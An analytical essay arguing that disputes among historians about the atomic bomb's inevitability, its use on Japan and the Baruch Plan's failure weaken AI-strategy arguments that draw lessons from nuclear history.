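# How disputes among historians weaken AI strategies built on nuclear history

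## What do AI strategists take from nuclear history?

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and researchers should do about increasingly capable AI systems, including whether to slow their development, who should control them, and how rival states might reach agreements. The field is young and has few cases of its own, so its writers often turn to the United States' development and use of the atomic bomb in the Second World War. They treat this history as a precedent for how to act now.

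Three lessons from the 1940s matter most here. The first is that the bomb was inevitable, because somebody was going to build it once physicists knew how to split uranium. The second is that using it on Japan was necessary, because the alternative was a longer war and more deaths. The third is that international control (the 1940s term for placing atomic energy under multilateral rules or an international agency) had to fail. Each lesson contains a historical premise, a claim about the past that a strategy depends on, and historians dispute all three.

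In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) draws lessons for AI from one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Barak learned from it how many scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States independently saw that a bomb was possible. "It truly was inevitable," he writes. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have got it. He expects AI to follow the same course, with costs falling until whatever can be built is built. He therefore argues that a pause in AI development is unlikely to make a long-term difference and may leave several competitors reaching the same capabilities at about the same time.

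Barak says that the decisions of first movers matter a great deal, and that how people use a technology is not inevitable even if the technology itself is. But a commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Reflections* took its practical message to be that AI governance should worry less about slowdowns and more about helping civilisation thrive as AI advances. A good part of the support for this large policy conclusion is a claim about physicists in 1939.

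The other two lessons also appear in AI writing, usually in passing. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Michael Posner of New York University explains the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt by saying that winning the race for the bomb would bring victory, shorten the fighting and save lives. But the letter is dated August 2, 1939, a month before the war in Europe began. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* describes it as being about the possibility of powerful bombs and about Germany having stopped its sales of uranium. Posner seems to have applied the justification of 1945 to the letter of 1939.

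*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as proof that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would gain. It recommends designing AI agreements to make giving up sovereignty politically easier. A 2026 LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, uses the same failure to discuss the choice between racing towards superintelligent AI and pausing, though its author is unsure which of the plan's lessons matter most.

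### The events, 1938 to 1951

Most of these writers outline the same events. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives most of the later dates. It is a study of the years 1944 to 1951, written for people who work on AI governance.

- December 1938: In Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus.
- Early 1939: Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realise that fission might sustain a chain reaction. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the three discoveries within about a week of one another.
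- August 2, 1939: Einstein, with Szilard's help, writes to Roosevelt.
- 1941–1942: The United States commits itself to the Manhattan Project, which goes on to employ over 130,000 people.
- May–August 1944: The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Winston Churchill, and then Roosevelt, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control.
- April–May 1945: Roosevelt dies and Harry Truman succeeds him. Germany surrenders.
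- July 16, 1945: The first atomic bomb explodes in a test in New Mexico.
- August 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. The Soviet Union invades Japanese-held Manchuria, also on August 9. Japan announces its surrender on August 15.
- December 1945: In Moscow the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agree on a United Nations commission for atomic energy. The Soviets had put the subject last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.
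- March 1946: An American committee completes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposes an international authority to own and run dangerous atomic activities.
- June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the Baruch Plan, a revised proposal with sanctions that no veto could block. Five days later the Soviet Union answers with a plan to ban and destroy the weapons first.
- December 1946: Ten members of the commission vote for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstain, which amounts to a veto.
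- August 29, 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1951: The United States is at work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tests in November 1952. The United Nations dissolves its atomic energy commission in 1952 too.

Sources differ even on when the Manhattan Project began. The National Park Service gives the official date as June 18, 1942. Zaidi and Dafoe start in October 1941, and Barak starts in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. The choice matters little, except that Barak's figure of "a little less than three years" from start to successful test is correct only if the project began in September 1942.

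### A review of 43 works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, is the fullest survey of how far AI research depends on nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, combining "artificial intelligence" with nuclear keywords such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". Hatz looked for works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and checked reference lists for more. The final set had 43 works, after Hatz excluded those that engaged too thinly with any nuclear case or theory, those that recommended nothing for AI, and those that argued only for extending existing law to particular AI applications such as weapons.

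Leaving out works without recommendations makes sense in a review of lessons, but it probably also biases the sample. It would have excluded work by a historian who studied the 1940s and concluded that the record was too unsettled to support any advice.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, and the three disputed lessons affect some more than others. They most affect work on the early development and governance of transformative technologies, which studies the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. Work on international security is the next most affected. It borrows ideas about deterrence and rivalry, and some of it also explains why the Baruch Plan failed. Work on international institutions draws mostly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and on later arms control treaties. Work on domestic safety regulation draws on nuclear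 power's rules for licensing, liability and incident reporting. A proposal that AI developers report near-misses, as reactor operators do, doesn't depend on any view of Hiroshima.

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually say that AI is too different from the bomb because it is a general-purpose technology, it consists of software that inspectors would struggle to detect, and private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that the analogy has three uses that don't require close similarity.

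AI strategists take concepts from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers deter each other because neither would survive a war, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters a state from a bid for dominance through AI. Strategists also take cautionary lessons, and they can learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Nuclear history also broadens the range of policies they consider. Bohr proposed international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an American committee proposed handing dangerous atomic work to a world authority, so a proposal for an international monopoly over computing resources deserves at least a hearing.

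This is a good answer to the complaint about similarity, but it doesn't address whether the history is accurate. Hatz lists several limits of reasoning from the past, but disagreement among historians is not one of them. She notes, drawing on Ord, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that complex processes rarely unfold the same way twice. She also cites Zaidi and Dafoe on the problem of relying on a single case and on possible biases in the historical record. She calls for humility and for care not to overstate conclusions.

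The item closest to historians' disputes is bias in the record, which is a different problem. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written relatively little about the Soviet side, and that even on the American side they can use only what historians chose to explore. Such gaps leave a strategist with too little information, whereas a dispute leaves two or three well-documented accounts that conflict. Hatz reports disagreement among AI writers, for example over secrecy. Ord thinks nuclear secrets leaked too badly for secrecy to be relied on, while Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm. But the chapter's reference list includes none of the historians who made Hiroshima a controversy, and a reader could finish the chapter without learning that there was one.

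### What historians disagree about

J. Samuel Walker's 1990 article *The Decision to Use the Bomb* surveys what historians have written about the bomb and shows how much the accepted account can change. In 1961 Herbert Feis concluded that Japan would have surrendered within months without the bomb, but that American leaders used it for military reasons. In 1965 Gar Alperovitz argued that they used it mainly to impress the Soviet Union. Walker attributes the impact of Alperovitz's book partly to newly opened sources and partly to its timing, as Americans were growing uneasy about Vietnam and scholars were starting to argue over the origins of the Cold War. By the late 1970s most scholars had settled on a mixture of military and diplomatic motives. Truman's diary notes, published in 1980, and his letters to his wife, published in 1983, then reopened parts of the question.

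Each historian's or school's account of what happened and why is a reading, and there are three main readings of Hiroshima.

- The traditionalist reading is that the United States used the bomb to end the war quickly, and that it saved the lives an invasion would have cost.
- The revisionist reading is that Japan was close to surrender, and that the United States used the bomb largely to impress the Soviet Union.
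- The middle-ground reading is that ending the war was the main motive, and that neither side's simple story fits the records.

Walker belongs to the middle ground. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *J. Samuel Walker's Interview*, recorded in 2016, he calls both of the older readings seriously flawed. History News Network's *What Recent Scholarship Concludes About Hiroshima* (2005), which summarizes a later survey by Walker, already treats the middle ground as a school of its own. But historians still disagree. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes a workshop where Walker presented this emerging consensus and said the debate had cooled, after which another historian, Peter Kuznik, argued vigorously for the revisionists. Wellerstein (2013), in a blog post also called *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, still finds the middle ground the most plausible of the three readings.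 In an interview with the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he says of historical accounts that "there are just interpretations", some more compelling than others. That view may be a little too relaxed, but a strategist who cites "what history shows" has usually picked a reading, knowingly or not.

### The five steps of a historical lesson

Breaking a lesson from history into steps helps show where a dispute among historians weakens it. Barak's argument about pauses has five steps, and most other lessons from history have the same ones.

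1. What happened: physicists in six countries saw that a bomb was possible soon after the discovery of fission, and the United States built one by July 1945.
2. Why it happened: the science was open to anyone competent, and the cost of a new technology falls steeply with time.
3. What would have happened otherwise: without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years late and probably in several countries.
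4. What holds in general: what can be built will be built.
5. What carries over to AI: AI will also get cheaper and easier to build, so pauses will make little long-term difference.

The claim about a world without the Manhattan Project is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, so nobody can check it directly against the historical record. Ord points out that all five major powers in the war tried to build a bomb, which makes the episode "something of a natural experiment", but none of them did so in a world without an American project.

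Historians usually agree on the events and disagree about the cause and the counterfactual, though they also dispute plain facts, such as what Japanese officials were prepared to offer in July 1945. Feis and Alperovitz, for example, both held that the war would have ended soon without the bomb, but they disagreed about why Truman used it. A strategist can cite either man on whether the bomb was needed, but has to choose between them on how leaders behave when they alone hold a new weapon.

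Everyone accepts that the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, but AI strategists draw different lessons from it because they disagree about the cause. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a RAND study that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, so AI proposals should not lock in one country's lead. ControlAI blames attachment to sovereignty and wants agreements that make ceding authority easier. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have changed the outcome. If they are right, addressing either problem alone would not have saved the plan, and a modern proposal that addresses only one is less promising than its designers think.

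Other objections concern different steps in Barak's argument. Another commenter on his post listed weapons that states could have built but apparently did not, including various bioweapons, nuclear bombs larger than any so far, and a proposed space warship driven by nuclear explosions. This objection is to the general rule, and it would stand even if Barak were exactly right about the 1940s. The familiar complaint that AI is unlike the bomb is an objection only to applying the rule to AI. Barak makes part of that complaint himself, stressing that AI has many uses besides destruction and that physicists could estimate a bomb's power on paper, while nobody can do the same for future AI.

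So answering one objection does not answer another. Even if AI resembled the bomb in every respect that mattered, a strategist would still need to know why the bomb came when it did and whether anyone could have stopped it, and would have to learn this from historians who disagree. A lesson's conclusion can also stand without its historical premise if it has other support. Barak could drop 1939 and argue from the falling cost of computing, but he would then be relying on a forecast about computers instead of a precedent.

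The same steps show how exposed each of Hatz's three uses is to historians' disputes. Borrowing concepts is fairly safe, because the logic of deterrence doesn't depend on Truman's motives. Widening the imagination requires little more than the fact that serious people made radical proposals, however sincerely the American government backed them. Cautionary lessons are the most exposed, because "avoid this, because it failed for that reason" asserts a cause and usually a counterfactual.

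The complaint that AI is unlike the bomb can rest on a disputed premise. Several of the works in Hatz's review contrast today's lack of agreement about AI risk with the world's unified response to Hiroshima. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency at the University of Vienna, questions this view of the 1940s in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* She calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the time believed they could not prevent the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to establish. If she is right, there was less consensus in the 1940s than the contrast implies, and AI and the bomb may be more alike in this respect than the critics say.

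## Was the atomic bomb inevitable?

Boaz Barak's claim that the atomic bomb was inevitable could mean that somebody would have built one eventually, that somebody would have built one by about 1945, or that no attempt at restraint could have mattered. His case against pausing AI, in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, depends on the claim about restraint. But most of his evidence concerns the number of physicists who saw that a bomb was possible, which supports only the claim that somebody would have built one eventually.

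Someone can be certain that a weapon is coming and still care a great deal whether it arrives in 1945 or 1955, and who has it first. Even Barak allows for a delay of several years. So the disagreement is about how long anyone could have delayed the bomb, and whether the delay would have been worthwhile.

### How quickly the idea spread

The best evidence that someone would eventually have built a bomb is how quickly physicists moved once they knew about fission. Leo Szilard thought of a neutron-driven chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. Ord lists no one else until after the news of fission came out in January 1939, which led to three near-simultaneous discoveries that year. Szilard had guessed that Fermi and Joliot-Curie would think of it too and planned to ask them both to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually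 persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published articles in *Nature* in March and April 1939. By the end of April the German war office had a secret uranium project. By 1941 the governments of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan had all funded work on the subject.

Given this history, it is hard to believe that the world could have avoided the bomb forever. Keeping the idea secret would have required every good nuclear physicist in half a dozen countries to stay silent, and one team's refusal was enough to end the attempt at secrecy.

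However, the five national programmes were not independent, which makes them weaker evidence that the bomb was inevitable. American physicists spent two years without considering a fast-neutron bomb, the only kind of uranium bomb that works, until the British told them about it. Soviet physicists wrongly concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, and they corrected the mistake only after spies brought them American and British results in 1943. They also learned about plutonium through spying. Several countries had the basic idea independently, but far fewer worked out how to turn it into a weapon without help.

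Fission also took longer to discover than it had to. Fermi's team in Rome was splitting uranium nuclei in 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Hahn and Strassmann recognised what was happening four years later. Szilard had already thought of the chain reaction, so if somebody had followed up Noddack's suggestion, the race for the bomb could have started in peacetime, around 1935. This suggests that the bomb could have arrived at many dates other than 1945, though it doesn't make an eventual bomb less likely.

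### Why the bomb came in 1945

The American programme nearly stalled. After Einstein's letter, Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the government's standards bureau, and for about three years the work was underfunded and poorly managed. In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare isotope that sustains a fast chain reaction. An earlier French estimate had been 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons. *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the bomb, credits this change from tons to kilograms with making the weapon conceivable and strengthening Britain's voice in discussions with the Americans.

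The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to follow up the calculation, and in July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible. Briggs received a copy, filed it away and did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence of the University of California about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on October 9, 1941, and Ord treats Oliphant's visit as a turning point.

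Oliphant's role may be exaggerated. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had also learned of the British findings that summer through official channels, so Oliphant's visit may have saved months rather than made the project possible. But even a six-month delay in an otherwise identical programme would have moved the first test to January 1946. Most historians estimate that Japan would have surrendered by then, leaving a peacetime government to decide whether to finish the bomb.

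The spending records show how much depended on that political decision. From late 1939 to September 1942 the United States spent $15 million on the bomb. Over the next three years it spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much. According to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), about 80% of the costs to the end of 1945 went on the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Most of the project was heavy industry, on a scale that no country would build without deciding to.

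Ord's report gives inconsistent figures for the size of the Manhattan Project relative to the American economy. It puts the peak at about a two-thousandth of GDP in one place and at 0.4%, eight times as much, in two others. The cost records support the higher figure. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945, with 1944 as the most expensive year. By Ord's count, 51% of the money was spent in 1944, which is a little over $900 million, or 0.4% of an economy of roughly $220 billion. A two-thousandth of GDP would have been about $110 million.

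The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) also gives 0.4% of GDP, along with 1% of federal spending, but names 1946 as the peak year. The year looks like a mistake, because the two percentages together imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, as it was in 1944 but not in 1946.

The corrected figure makes the bomb seem less inevitable. A government might find 0.05% of GDP in its research budget without much argument. But the bomb took 0.4%, the same share as the Apollo moon programme at its peak, and spending on that scale needs a president who wants the project.

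Roosevelt's government also greatly underestimated the cost of the bomb. The MAUD Committee had estimated that a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original American estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the final cost was $2.2 billion by 1946. An accurate estimate in 1941 might have ended the project. Ord makes a similar point about the plutonium bomb, which worked in the end. He thinks the Americans might well have given up on it if they had foreseen how hard it would be to detonate.

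None of the other wartime programmes came close to building a bomb. The Soviet Union gave its project lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and had only about 20 scientists on it in 1943. Japan had around 100 researchers and too little uranium. Britain had the best early theory but chose to pool its effort with the Americans. Of the five powers that tried, only the United States had a bomb by 1945. It was the richest of the five and far from the bombing, and many of Europe's best physicists had fled there.

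The bomb could also have come sooner. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist who once worked for the physicist Edward Teller recalls Teller saying over lunch that General Groves's bad decision in 1942 about how to separate uranium had delayed the end of the war by about a year. The story is secondhand, and Teller was an old man who liked to be right about such things. But Ord gives an independent reason to take it seriously. The wartime teams abandoned the gas centrifuge for separating uranium, but small groups made it work after the war with fairly minor changes, and it was about 50 times as efficient as other methods.

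### What the physicists could not write down

A country with the physics and the money still had to build a bomb. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists of technology, studied this problem in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They focused on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pick up by working alongside others and can't fully write down. If bomb-making depends on it, a published idea or even a stolen blueprint is far from enough to build one.

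Their best evidence is how badly the founders of Los Alamos underestimated the work. In The Independent, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000.

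Much of the growth came from problems that had looked minor. The designers had expected to buy a military gun that would fire one piece of uranium into another, but found that nobody made one fast, small and light enough. Then in 1944 they learned that plutonium from reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that a gun design would have fizzled. They had to crush a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives instead, which required new methods of casting explosives, new detonators, new cameras and much trial and error.

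Later programmes had much of this in writing but still progressed slowly. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the first five states to test a bomb.

| State | Start of development | First test | Began by copying an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No |
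| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Probably not |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The British took five years, even though more than twenty of their scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. They never found a way to cast explosives without uneven shrinkage, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

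These cases particularly weaken Barak's argument that costs fall steeply with time. He points out that many countries built bombs more cheaply after the war. But those countries followed the United States, which had shown that a bomb would work, published an official account of how it had made the materials, and lost its design secrets to spies. Their programmes therefore don't show how much cheaper a bomb would have become by 1950 if nobody had built one. Even the improved centrifuges came from post-war teams that had a nuclear industry to supply.

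The argument from tacit knowledge also has limits, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons-laboratory staff, many of whom had reason to stress the value of experience because a ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. Every new nuclear state's first test appears to have succeeded, which counts against the claim that the skills are very hard to recreate. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a state can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and that a crude bomb may be simpler than the ones their interviewees designed.

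The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s is also evidence against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded within about three years, but only on paper. They did not have to cast explosives or machine plutonium, the steps where the British and Soviet teams lost most of their time.

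The need for tacit knowledge delayed states by years rather than decades, and it didn't stop those that kept trying. It is an argument against the view that the bomb had to arrive by a fixed date, but it would count against the bomb's eventual arrival only if states had tended to give up. The table can't show whether they did, because it lists only programmes that succeeded.

### Why the German programme stayed small

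Germany's was the most important of the failed bomb programmes, because fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the British and American ones. Historians agree that the German programme stayed small, but they have argued for decades about why, mostly about Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist. Wellerstein says the Germans came "not very close at all" to a bomb, since they never got from laboratory work to industrial production. He thinks this matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

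Samuel Goudsmit gave the first influential explanation of why Germany did not build a bomb. He was the scientific head of Alsos, the American mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what German physicists had done. In his 1947 book *Alsos*, he blamed the damage Nazi control had done to German science, the complacency of its leaders, and Heisenberg's misunderstanding of how a bomb would work. Paul Lawrence Rose made a harsher version of this argument in 1998. He argued that Heisenberg believed for most of the war that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, and that he would have built one for Hitler had he known how.

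Thomas Powers argued nearly the reverse in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). In his reading, Heisenberg understood well enough what a bomb required and used his position to discourage the project by stressing its difficulties to officials who might have funded it.

Mark Walker, who worked through the German nuclear programme's own records in the 1980s, thinks that neither incompetence nor resistance explains much about Germany's failure to build a bomb. In the winter of 1941–42, German army officials asked whether nuclear weapons could affect the war. The physicists answered that a bomb was possible in principle but years away, and the army gave up control of the project. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard much the same from Heisenberg in June 1942. The physicists carried on with reactor research on a modest budget. In Walker's account, German and American results had been roughly comparable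 until that winter, and they differed afterwards because only the American government decided to build factories.

German physicists made several technical errors. They measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also spent years on reactors with uranium in layers, although a lattice of separate pieces works better. A group under Kurt Diebner had been testing uranium cubes since about 1942 and getting better results than the rival group under Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous physicist, who was slow to adopt the design. Ord therefore dates the first German lattice too late, to February 1945.

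Rose and Powers draw opposite conclusions from the Farm Hall transcripts, which were supposed to settle the matter. The British secretly recorded ten German scientists held at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946, and released the transcripts in 1992. When the news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it, and that evening he explained to Otto Hahn why a bomb would need a ton or more of uranium-235. Rose takes this as proof that he had never done the calculation properly. But Hahn replied by asking why Heisenberg used to speak of 50 kilograms, and about a week later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with the physics roughly right. Powers takes this quick correction as a sign that he had known all along. A German army report of February 1942 had also put the amount at between 10 and 100 kilograms, so someone in the programme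 knew roughly how much was needed.

The transcripts give less support to the claim of moral resistance. On the night of Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had failed because they hadn't really wanted to succeed, and Hahn said he didn't believe it. Max von Laue, another of the ten, wrote years later that the group had worked out this version of events during their captivity. Heisenberg's remarks that night were closer to Walker's account. He said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had the courage to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

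Niels Bohr's unsent letters to Heisenberg are also evidence against Powers's account. Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and later said he had been hinting that physicists on both sides might hold back from making a bomb. Bohr drafted the letters from 1957 onwards, and his family released them in 2002. He remembered no such hint. He recalled Heisenberg saying that atomic weapons would decide a long war, and had the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop them. But Bohr was writing some sixteen years after the meeting, and Heisenberg could hardly have spoken plainly in an occupied city, so the letters are better evidence of what Bohr heard than of what Heisenberg meant.

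Walker's reading fits this evidence best. It explains why competent people made mistakes and didn't correct them, since a small project with no deadline can continue for years with a wrong measurement. It also explains why nobody minded much when Heisenberg said different things about the critical mass.

The lesson a strategist can draw about restraint from Germany's wartime bomb programme depends on which historian is right. If Powers is right, a few scientists did hold back a weapon, and the claim that restraint never matters is false. If Rose is right, Germany's physicists would have built a bomb if they could, and the world was lucky that they made errors. According to Walker, nobody was trying to hold the programme back, and it stayed small because officials judged that it wouldn't produce a weapon in time to affect the war.

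### Was the race an illusion?

Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance and existential risk, has used this history to warn against racing to build advanced AI. His argument requires only that the German programme stayed small, whatever the reason. The Manhattan Project scientists mistakenly believed they were racing Hitler, when Germany had decided against an all-out effort in 1942. American leaders would probably not have paid for such an effort without the scientists' advocacy, and they would have found it hard to justify after the war. So the mistake mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by about a decade. Belfield fears that people who worry about AI risk could one day support a crash programme against a rival who isn't racing.

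*We could have been nuke-free* (2019), an admiring review of Peter Watson's book *Fallout* in the left-wing paper Green Left, goes further. It concludes that nuclear weapons need never have been built because Germany abandoned the bomb in 1942. This repeats Barak's mistake in the opposite direction. The Manhattan Project was unnecessary as a defence against Hitler, but we can't infer from that what Stalin would have done in 1950.

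Belfield's version is more careful, and it has two parts that need separate tests.

The claim that the race was an illusion is right for most of the Manhattan Project but wrong for the years before it. Germany had a secret uranium project from April 1939, before Einstein wrote his letter, and Ord judges that it reached a moderate level of government support that year, well ahead of the United States. When Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, the German army still ran its project, so there was real competition. That competition faded over the next nine months, just as the American programme was getting started, and the United States spent nearly all of the $1.8 billion after that.

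Going ahead with the bomb was reasonable given what people could have known at the time. In 1941 an American official knew that fission had been discovered in Berlin, that Germany had some of the world's best physicists, that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled, and that it had captured the heavy water plant in Norway. He also had a British report saying that a bomb would work. He could not have known about a decision Germany had not yet made. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante".

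The Americans' later mistake was failing to check whether Germany was building a bomb. Ord is surprised that Britain and the United States spied so little on the German programme, given that it was the main reason for their own and that they were willing to sabotage its heavy water. A spy in 1942 might not have settled the question, since he would have found Heisenberg still working on reactors and asking for heavy water. But plants on the scale of the American ones would have been hard to hide, and by early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large project. Groves was not satisfied until the Alsos mission found Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg that November. Even then, almost everyone kept working on the American bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign because he had learned that there was no German bomb to deter.

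Nearly everybody stayed, which suggests that fear of Germany was no longer what kept the project going by late 1944. The start of the project also complicates Belfield's account. The fear had been there since 1939, and for three years it produced only a badly run committee and $15 million. The change came in 1941, when scientists estimated that a bomb was practical within the war. Fear of Hitler seems to have been necessary for the Manhattan Project, but it clearly wasn't enough.

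Belfield's estimate of a decade's delay is probably at the high end. The Soviet Union, the most likely other builder, took four years from 1945, with Stalin's full support and Fuchs's description of the American bomb. The usual estimate is that spying saved one to two years, so the same effort without spies would have produced a bomb in 1950 or 1951. But Stalin made his greatest effort because of Hiroshima, and without it he might have waited. He would have had to wait four or five years to delay a Soviet bomb until 1955.

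The United States took about three years to go from serious commitment to its first test. For the first American bomb to arrive in 1955, the country would have had to put off that commitment until 1952, two years into the Korean War, when its military spending had already risen sharply. Britain was a third candidate because it had done the early theoretical work and its leaders wanted a bomb badly enough after the war to build one on a tight budget.

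Much of the American bomb's cost came from haste, which weakens Belfield's argument that no peacetime government would have spent 0.4% of GDP on it. Barak notes that the Americans pursued several methods at once so that one failure wouldn't stop them. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A peacetime government could have chosen plutonium alone, as the Soviet Union, Britain and France did for their first bombs.

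A delay of five to ten years seems a fair guess, given Barak's estimate of "several years" and Belfield's of a decade, but it is only a guess. In an article on whether the bomb would have come without Einstein, Wellerstein warns that nobody can change one variable in the past and know the outcome. Here the variable is the largest industrial project of the war, and removing it would also have changed how the war with Japan ended, what Stalin feared and what physicists did with their careers.

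### Could restraint have mattered?

The one real attempt at restraint before 1945 was Szilard's campaign for secrecy, which had mixed results. He could not persuade Joliot-Curie, so the chain reaction became public. He did get Fermi to withhold his results on graphite, and the Germans, who had measured graphite wrongly, never found their mistake. Fermi's silence may have helped keep Hitler from getting a reactor. German inattention also helped, since Soviet physicists published good figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and German physicists seem not to have noticed.

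Germany's decision in 1942 not to pursue an atomic bomb counts against the rule that what can be built will be built, even though the decision was not made on moral grounds. A government with the necessary physicists and a desperate need for new weapons considered building the bomb and chose to spend its money elsewhere. Barak can reply that this only postponed the bomb, which the United States built three years later. That is true, but the United States built it largely out of fear of Germany.

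In the introduction to *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie argues that belief in a technology's future can help bring that future about, because people invest on the strength of it. MacKenzie's example is Moore's Law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of components on a chip, which chipmakers used as a target in their own plans. The bomb's history is somewhat similar. American scientists wanted a bomb because they thought Germany would have one, and the Soviet Union expanded its project after it learned that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on one. Each government helped bring the bomb about by treating it as something that was coming anyway. MacKenzie doesn't claim that belief is enough by itself, and the bomb was possible only because uranium can be split. But if expecting a rival's bomb was one cause of the bomb, better information about rivals could have changed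 when it arrived.

None of this shows that a deliberate pause would have worked. No government attempted one before 1945, so neither Barak nor his opponents can cite a wartime example. But the date of the bomb's arrival was easy to shift, and a filed report, an optimistic estimate and a German budget decision may each have moved it by months or years. To conclude from this that pauses make little long-term difference, Barak would have to show that another five or ten years without the bomb would have changed nothing important. That depends partly on whether states could have agreed to control a bomb that arrived later.

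## Why did the United States use the bomb, and who decided?

Germany surrendered three months before Hiroshima, so the fear of a German bomb that launched the Manhattan Project can't explain why the United States used the bomb on Japan. American leaders may have wanted to end the war quickly or to impress Stalin, or they may have let existing plans go ahead without much thought. These explanations differ about who was in charge as well as about motive, so asking why President Truman chose to use the bomb already assumes that he made a choice.

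### Stimson's article

The standard version of the traditionalist reading comes from Henry Stimson's (1947) *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, a Harper's Magazine article that gave the first authoritative account of how the government had reached its decision. Stimson had been Secretary of War and was responsible for the recommendation to Truman. He presented the bombing as a grave decision by people who had thought hard about it, and called it "our least abhorrent choice".

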